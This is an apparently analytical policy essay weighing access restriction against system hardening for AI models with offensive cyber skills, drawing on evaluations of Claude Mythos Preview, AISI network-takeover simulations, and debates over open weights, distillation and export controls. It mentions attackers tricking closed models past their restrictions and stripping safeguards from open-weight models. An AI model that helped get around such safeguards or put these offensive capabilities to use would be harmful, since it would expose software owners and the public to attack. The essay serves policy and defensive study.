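# Restricting access or hardening systems: two strategies for dangerous AI cyber capabilities

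## What the two strategies are and why the choice became urgent

Nonproliferation and defense-in-depth are two strategies for limiting the harm that attackers could do with artificial intelligence (AI) models that are good at breaking into computers. Nonproliferation, or restricting access, means limiting who can obtain such models. Defense-in-depth means expecting the models to spread anyway and putting several layers of protection around the systems they could attack, so that if one layer fails, another may still stop the attack. Hardening is the work of building and repairing those layers.

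Offensive-capable AI models can find software flaws, write working attack code, or carry out multi-step intrusions well enough to matter to real attackers. For years, people argued about them mostly as a future possibility. That changed on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of what it could do to other people's software.

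### The steps of an attack

An attack on a computer system typically has four steps. The attacker first finds a flaw, then builds an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not intend. The attacker then moves from the first compromised machine through the rest of the network, and finally reaches the target, such as a customer database or the controls of a water pump.

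People often conflate the first two steps, discovery and exploitation. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes them using a buffer overflow, a programming mistake that lets data spill past its allotted memory. Discovery means finding the lines of code that permit the overflow. Exploitation means working out the exact input that uses the overflow to crash the program or, better for the attacker, to run any code they choose. A model can be good at discovery and poor at exploitation, which matters for policy.

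Some attackers need neither step, because a stolen password or a convincing fake email gets them in. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that it expected AI to help most with that kind of deception over the next two years, and hardly at all with movement inside a network. AI models now help at all four steps. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a model had taken over a simulated corporate network from start to finish.

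Attackers and defenders treat a flaw very differently depending on whether a fix exists. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, often because the software's maker does not know about it. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, but it stays dangerous on every machine where the fix has not been installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system.

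Attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker compares the software before and after the fix, locates what changed and works back to the flaw. This used to take specialists a long time, and the delay protected people. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix that would have stopped it. Of 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

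### Attackers and the models within their reach

Attackers fall roughly into states, organized criminals and novices. States have the staff and money to hunt for zero-days. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Organized criminals are skilled but have fewer resources. NCSC expected the more capable ones to get around the safeguards on commercial models and then sell AI-enabled tools as a service. Novices, who include hacktivists and opportunists, start with little skill. They are among the likely customers for those tools, so they may gain capabilities from skilled criminals without using the underlying model themselves.

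NCSC also judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. It expected that skilled people would still have to be involved.

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, refuse requests or withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), run the model privately and modify it, and nobody can recall it. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that attackers can trick a closed model into ignoring its restrictions, or they can use an open-weight model, whose restrictions are absent or easy to remove. Access limits can therefore slow the use of a closed model, but they do little about a capability once an open-weight model offers it.

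### What each strategy tries to change

Nonproliferation limits who gets the capability. A developer can withhold a model, sell it only to vetted customers, train it to refuse dangerous requests and guard its parameters against theft. Defense-in-depth reduces the harm people can do once they have the capability. Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them, shorten the patch gap, rewrite critical software in programming languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes, and divide networks so that breaking into one machine does not give access to the rest. Good backups also reduce the harm, because a victim who can recover in a day loses less.

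A government or company can pursue both strategies. For example, a developer can withhold a model from the public but give it to people who secure widely used software. This is called differential access, which means giving vetted defenders stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else, or giving them access to those capabilities earlier.

The strategies do compete, though, for money and for experts' attention. CSIS wants Congress to pay for security work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and money spent enforcing access limits does not reach any of them. CSIS also supports a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release and a national hardening effort. Both would need the same technical experts, and CSIS observes that the country has few in this field and that almost all of them work in the private sector.

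The two strategies conflict most sharply over whether defenders get the models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the improvements that make it better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A rule that keeps such a model from criminals will also keep it from a hospital security team that nobody has vetted. In 2025, the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defense by 2027. It expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion to fall behind.

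### Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in a few weeks of testing the model found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. To find such flaws, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a one-paragraph prompt asking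 it to find a vulnerability. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic was most worried about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that one of the main reasons for holding Mythos Preview back was that it could turn flaws into components of an attack and then join them into a complete attack. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

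That comparison was narrow because its target imitated only one part of Firefox and lacked the sandbox, the barrier that normally stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, was a harder test. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code inside Chrome, and leaves the engine's own sandbox on. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code in 21 of the 41 cases. Only one other model on the scoreboard did so, in two cases, and it needed proprietary supporting software.

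The model could also exploit N-days. Xiao and colleagues gave it 21 security fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, without the source code, and for eight of them it built a full attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. These attacks cost about $2,000 each on average. An attacker still has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but the step that used to require the rarest expertise had become cheap. It may also have become easier for unskilled people. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning, though engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, so this is weak evidence at best.

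Independent evidence on the later steps of an attack comes from AISI, which had built a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with a model that could do so.

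However, nobody was defending these networks, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The results do not refute NCSC's forecast about full automation, which concerned advanced attacks, but they make it seem less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

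Anthropic withheld the model mostly because of timing. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. But they worried that attackers might gain the advantage during the transition if developers released models carelessly. So Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The project began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said it eventually wanted to let users deploy models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

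*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, classifies Glasswing as a differential access program. The program restricts access to a capability and uses the time gained to harden systems, so supporters of either strategy can cite it as an example.

### How well the evidence supported the claims

Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's claims because the company withheld the details of over 99 percent of the flaws, which had no fix yet. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let it prove later that it had the reports at the time. Some security professionals were unimpressed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier even called the affair a marketing stunt.

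In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a mixed conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic about building exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, and Epoch AI gave two reasons for this: some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and scores on several of the older benchmarks were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

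The interval is wide, and the developers supplied some of the underlying scores. But the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's runs, and AISI ran its own simulations, so it seems hard to deny that AI models made a leap of some size in building exploits.

It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Glasswing had just put a lot of money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were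 already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

If that is right, withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers mainly the second step of an attack. Excluded defenders also lost less than the headlines implied, because they could still search their own code with models already on the market. Carlini and colleagues urged them to do this, and thought that projects new to such tools could find many hundreds of flaws. But excluded defenders did lose help with writing working exploits, which are good proof that a flaw is real. A team with more bug reports than it can handle needs that proof to decide what to fix first.

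### The frontier since then

Some AI models can now do more than Mythos Preview. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level. A model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave the same rating to a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that the company has released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

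## The case for restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for restricting access. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They think rival states can deter one another from the worst uses of AI, but terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable, so they want governments to limit what those actors can do. Their model is the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which they credit with uniting the great powers to keep bomb material away from terrorists.

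### The three pillars

The strategy of restricting access has three parts, which aim to stop malicious people from building a dangerous model, stealing one, or getting help from someone else's.

Compute security aims to control who can build powerful models. Training one takes many specialized chips, most of which sit in large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium, which means knowing where they are, who has them and what they are for, and stopping smugglers from moving them. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could do some of the checking. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such features as "not intended to achieve perfect security", since they only have to make diverting chips harder and riskier.

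Information security aims to prevent theft. A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it is as free of the developer's control as someone who downloads an open-weight model. A laboratory therefore has to limit which employees can reach the weights, watch for dishonest insiders and protect its research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "implausible" that a company could keep its weights from a superpower, but they want security good enough to stop weaker thieves.

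The remaining pillar, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, covers safeguards on the model itself, since someone without chips or stolen weights can still ask a commercial model for help. The developer can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, and check the identity of customers who have a good reason to use risky functions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Supporters of nonproliferation therefore rely on defense-in-depth too, but they put the layers around the model rather than around potential targets such as hospitals.

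The pillars depend on one another. Safeguards on a closed service don't apply to a stolen copy of the model, and good security at one company can't stop a rival from training an equivalent model and publishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose open-weight releases of models with expert skill in virology, but they don't explicitly extend this to models that are good at hacking. Others do include hacking, such as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, who says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

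### The arguments

The simplest argument concerns what a developer can take back:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after the developer has published them.
2. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later.
3. Before release, nobody knows how much harm attackers will do with the model.
4. Therefore, if the harm could be severe, the developer should keep the model closed until it knows more.

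Even critics of nonproliferation such as Klyman and Piliero (2024), who reject most of the comparison with nuclear weapons in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. But the argument for holding a model back rests on an unstated assumption that doing so keeps the capability out of circulation. If a rival publishes an equally capable model a month later, the cautious developer has delayed the capability's spread by only a month. The argument is therefore good advice for a developer that is well ahead, or for all developers acting together, but weaker advice for one of five companies at the same level.

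Another argument is about numbers:

1. An attacker needs one flaw that the defenders overlooked, while the defenders have to protect everything.
2. A few capable attackers can do great harm.
3. Wide access gives the capability to almost everyone, and so to those few.
4. Therefore, wide access can do more harm than good even if nearly all users are honest.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 connected devices, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being fully up to date. If the devices are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is not. A model that can search for long periods at little expense is well suited to finding that device. But getting in is only one step of an attack. If a further, independent layer stopped nine intruders in ten, the attacker's chance would fall from 63 percent to about 6 percent. So defenders cannot rely on having no flaws, but it does not follow that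 they must lose.

Some evidence suggests that criminals want these capabilities. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google's threat intelligence group confirmed in May 2026 that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication and to build a working exploit for it. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike later said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organizations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Great harm from a handful of people is still mostly a forecast, but the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, by cyber or other means,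 as a credible concern.

The case for restricting access is stronger when owners cannot repair their systems quickly. Hospitals, water utilities and factories may run the same equipment for decades. Sometimes the operator cannot switch it off to install a fix, or the manufacturer has gone out of business, or other machinery works only with the old software. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting delay "patch lag", and it is a large part of why they expect attackers to have the advantage against infrastructure. Papadatos similarly contrasts a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week, with a hospital, which cannot. If owners cannot fix these systems before attackers get better tools, keeping those tools from attackers is one of the few protections available in the meantime.

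Equipment that nobody has updated in ten years has well-known flaws, and attackers can exploit many of them without an advanced model. Something else must already be protecting much of it, perhaps isolation from the internet, a lack of profit in attacking it, or fear of retaliation. This complicates the case for restriction, because restricting models helps only when a lack of skill is what stops attackers. That is probably true of many novices and some criminals, but much less true of states.

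Supporters can argue for restricting access even if it only delays attackers. The argument needs two premises: attackers do some harm in each month that they have a capability, and defenders fix at least a few things in each month that attackers lack it. A delay of any length then prevents the harm that would have happened during it, and attackers face somewhat better defenses when it ends. If misuse of a model would cost its victims $1 billion a year, a six-month delay saves them $500 million even if they do nothing in that time. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a sharp critique of the nuclear comparison, concedes that export controls provide some time and says that the policy question is how to use it.

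The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner objects that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, which would shorten the delay. It also depends on who is denied access. If defenders cannot use the model either, they will make fewer of the repairs that were supposed to justify the delay.

### The measures and whom they stop

**Protecting the weights.** The research organization RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels. Level 3 is roughly enough to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and the two levels above it are for states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is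 right, the companies can keep their models from most criminals but probably not from a capable state determined to steal them. Historical evidence is also discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

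Banks have to verify who their customers are, and an AI developer can do the same before it sells access to risky functions. Identity checks should deter novices, who would have to give their names before asking for an exploit, and they give investigators a record to follow. They are less effective against organizations that can pass for ordinary businesses. Anthropic says it found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and linked them to three Chinese AI companies, so somebody with enough money and patience can evidently open accounts in bulk.

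SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. People can sometimes bypass the safeguards on closed models, but the developer can fix weaknesses when they are found and monitor how people use the model. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes how Anthropic detected use of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. These measures should stop most novices and some criminals, but more capable criminals will get past some of them, as NCSC expected, and the measures don't cover open-weight models.

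Limits on chips work against adversaries that train frontier models, such as governments and companies. Ransomware gangs don't train these models, so a chip shortage affects them only slowly and indirectly, because developers may have fewer or weaker models to publish. The limits can also be evaded, and the AI Frontiers essay points to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Some officials have tried to control the finished model instead of the chip. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

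**Action against distillation.** Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A company sends a frontier model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the replies, so it gets part of the capability without stealing any weights. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported had about 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the subjects it listed included reasoning and coding but not hacking. Copying those skills could still help a model hack, because Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skills grew out of general skill at coding and reasoning. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation attempts through an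 industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Blocking distillation slows rival developers unless they can reach the same level with their own research. When it slows them, it also delays the criminals who would download their open models.

A developer can leave material about hacking out of a model's training data. Unlike identity checks and monitoring, this still has some effect after the developer publishes the weights, so it is one of the few measures available to companies that release open models. When Moonshot tried it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the result, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. A reduction of that size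 might frustrate a novice, but it would probably make little difference to a skilled criminal, who can supply some of the missing expertise, and even less to a state with its own researchers.

Together, the measures are well suited to stopping the people Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop. They keep out novices fairly well but hardly hinder the strongest states. They may not stop organized criminals, who have the skill to use an open-weight model and only need to wait for a good one.

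### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In the proposals to control AI's inputs, chips take the place of enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium because each needs an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. A large data center, like a nuclear plant, is also big enough for outsiders to detect and monitor.

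This comparison is reasonable up to a point. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Few other inputs to modern technology have such a narrow supply chain.

But chips are comparable to uranium only until a model is trained. Every new bomb needs more uranium, whereas people can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Governments that control chips can therefore limit how many organizations build a frontier model, but not how many people have one after somebody publishes it.

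Nuclear inspectors also have a specific activity to forbid. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but that no such boundary separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. Peaceful and harmful uses overlap especially heavily in cybersecurity, as Mythos Preview showed. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay from the German research center Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, offers a partial answer. It points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where the boundary lay, and that governments settled on one only after long political, legal and technical negotiation. Governments might also negotiate a boundary for AI, for instance by allowing models that find flaws and restricting models that turn them into working exploits. That boundary would hinder defenders, who use exploits to prove which flaws are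 real.

Nuclear weapons and AI models also age differently. The AI Frontiers essay notes that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous strategic value, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. The essay counts this against the nuclear comparison, and it does weaken the case for an all-or-nothing ban. But it makes temporary restriction more attractive, because if a hacking model is delayed by a year, defenders will already have fixed some of the flaws it could have used, whereas a bomb delayed by ten years is just as destructive.

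Checking compliance would be harder than it was for missiles. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Large runs are fairly visible because they need so many chips and so much power. But a monitor with enough access to confirm compliance could also learn how the other side's best laboratories work, so each side would have a reason to limit that access. The amount of computing used in training also won't always be a good guide to what a model can do, since developers can add capability by letting a finished model reason for longer.

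Nuclear history also suggests when rivals will cooperate. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nonproliferation Treaty fared better. According to work by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, it became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. Other countries may not see the same benefit, and Hatz notes that rules made by a few advanced states risk deepening global inequality.

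The United States and China may share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a long-running unofficial dialogue discuss what the two governments could do about it. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines so that attackers cannot choose whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions, a practice he calls "safety arbitrage". Zheng Lefeng agrees that both countries want to deny such groups dangerous capabilities. But he argues that they cannot copy the nuclear system, which relied on strict control of materials, legal duties on every government and a consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is too cheap and too widely sold for similar material controls to work. Qi Haotian would set rules against particular high-risk uses instead of broadly limiting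 the spread of capabilities, because broad limits could hold back poorer countries.

The arms-control scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) say in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, which is mainly about nuclear and biological weapons, that AI fits poorly with agreements in which states define, count and monitor a capability. They want laboratories, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before release, because there is much less room for it afterward. They cite Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview as an example of a company experimenting with a more restrictive release. Early restraint is probably the lesson from nuclear history that transfers best, since it depends on timing and not on finding an AI equivalent of uranium.

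### Whether restriction has to be perfect

Restricting access can be worthwhile even if some determined attackers still get the models. Critics often call restriction pointless for that reason, but the same reasoning would make nuclear nonproliferation pointless because it did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea. Governments had no perfect system available and, according to the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen essay, adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much remaining risk a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

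If a measure keeps a model from 90 percent of the people who would misuse it for hacking, the other 10 percent can still do damage, and they may well be the most skilled. But there are fewer of them, they have spent more time and money getting access, and the police have fewer suspects. Whether the restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on how much of the harm would have come from that 10 percent anyway. Partial restriction could help a lot against ransomware aimed at small hospitals and businesses, where many moderately skilled criminals each do some of the damage, but it would help very little against espionage by a major power.

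Restricting access works only while leaks stay small. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so the theft may add just one attacker, though a formidable one. Open publication gives the capability to everyone at once, including the people whom identity checks had kept out. Restriction can therefore remain useful despite a good deal of theft and fraud, but only until the least cautious developer with a comparable model publishes it.

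## The case for hardening systems and sharing capabilities widely

Supporters of hardening expect that somebody will soon publish a model as good as the restricted ones. They want hospitals, utilities and software makers to be ready for it, whatever governments decide about access. Many also want strong models to be widely available in the meantime, so that defenders can use them.

People often merge these views, but they are separate claims:

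1. Hardening deserves priority. An extra dollar, or an extra hour of an expert's time, does more good when it goes into protecting systems than into limiting who can obtain models.
2. Strong models should be widely available, including to people whom nobody has vetted.

The CSIS strategy, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams, accepts the claim about priority. It calls for every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. But it also favors trusted-access programs and a short government review before release, so it stops well short of supporting unrestricted availability. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), by the security researcher Joshua Saxe, defends both claims.

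Giving priority to hardening justifies making the strongest models widely available only if the people who harden systems need those models and vetting would keep too many of them out. This is doubtful for much of the work. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks: administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second factor, outdated software with known flaws, accounts with more rights than they need, networks without internal barriers, and broken logs. He wants defenders to clear this backlog with AI, which would presumably speed up the work. But a competent technician could fix most of it with tools that are years old, so hardening could deserve priority even if the strongest models stayed restricted.

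### The argument against relying on access limits

In May 2026 Columbia University's Knight Institute published an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that are predicted but not yet seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An executive order against open-weight releases would have all three, while a licensing law that Congress passed after a debate would have the first two. Their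 argument is about compulsion by the state, so it largely doesn't apply to a company's voluntary caution, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect government compulsion to escalate because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. A government determined to keep a capability from the public would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would stop. That is a fair question, but it does not show that governments cannot stop partway. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some partial measures themselves. They think well-designed evaluations before release could give defenders more time, and they regard chip export controls as a modest step, though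 one that does little to keep capabilities from the public.

The best argument for hardening is that it limits the damage if restriction fails. If a country relies mainly on limiting access, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train can defeat its whole defense. This matters even to someone who expects restriction to work. Suppose restriction has a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a failure would cost $10 billion without hardening but $4 billion with it. Hardening would then prevent an average of $1.2 billion in losses a year.

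They also appeal to history. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built better browsers and operating systems, improved how they distributed fixes, and tested software with automated tools called fuzzers. These tools were already finding flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited a lot, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. The US government did try to restrict encryption, with export controls and proposals for back doors, but courts and later administrations reversed most of this. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

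These precedents only partly fit today's models. Encryption mainly protects people and fuzzers mainly help with discovery, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits. The earlier transitions also caused harm; Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. They concede that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

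### The argument for sharing strong models

Saxe argues that closed models should be released widely. Defenders, he says, outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before releasing it. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed ones. They can remove the safeguards and train these models further for hacking, and Saxe doubts that they will rely on closed models whose developers are watching for them. He concludes that wide release, combined with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, would help defenders more than attackers.

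But if the lag is so short that attackers can get an equivalent open-weight model within months, so can defenders, and limiting the closed model delays defenders by only those months. Whether the limit helps overall then depends on which side would make better use of that time.

Saxe thinks defenders would benefit more than attackers from widely shared AI capabilities, because they are already losing and so have more to gain. He points out that a skilled, well-funded team can break into any organization without AI. But this applies mainly to skilled attackers. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the shortage of trained people has limited the number of attacks, since there are far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. If models can do the skilled work, companies that were never worth a skilled attacker's time become targets. IAPS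 is also more pessimistic than Saxe, because it thinks attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. Saxe's optimism is more plausible for large technology companies than for small utilities.

His argument for open-weight models is different and concerns dependence on China. He asks readers to imagine that 80 percent of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under the indirect control of the Chinese government, and that these models execute commands on those countries' servers. He admits that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers in secret, but he thinks dependence on Chinese models is by far the greater risk. He does not estimate either risk. His argument is also for good American open-weight models in general, which would not need to be especially good at hacking. A developer could try to filter out some of that skill, as Moonshot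 did, although the modest effect Moonshot reported suggests that much of it would remain.

Another argument is that no single company should decide who gets to defend themselves. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that Anthropic has limited staff, budget and expertise, so it will miss things. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will bear the consequences. This is a good reason to let more people search for flaws, but a weaker reason to give everyone the strongest model, because the same post reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public.

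### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to sort the measures that remain once a capability has spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact.

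Restricting access works on development and availability. Bernardi and colleagues are interested in what they call adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Because the definition holds diffusion fixed, it allows a planner to ask what a measure would be worth if access limits had failed completely. Adaptation can take three forms:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly for the attacker.
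- Defense makes it less likely that the use leads to the initial harm.
- Remedy reduces the impact after the initial harm has happened.

Suppose a small terrorist group has an open-weight model that can find flaws and write exploits, and it wants to cut off a town's water. The dangerous use is attacking the water utility with the model. The initial harm is that the group takes control of the pumps and treatment equipment. The impact is that the town, including its hospital, has no safe water.

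To avoid the attack, the utility can take its control panels off the public internet and stop publishing details of its staff and equipment, so the group has less to exploit. Governments can also agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. The threat of punishment is probably the less effective of these measures, since Bernardi and colleagues suggest that such groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

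The utility can separate its office computers from its pump controls, install fixes, train its staff to spot fake emails, and exchange warnings with other utilities. It might also fit a chemical pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose, whatever command the software sends.
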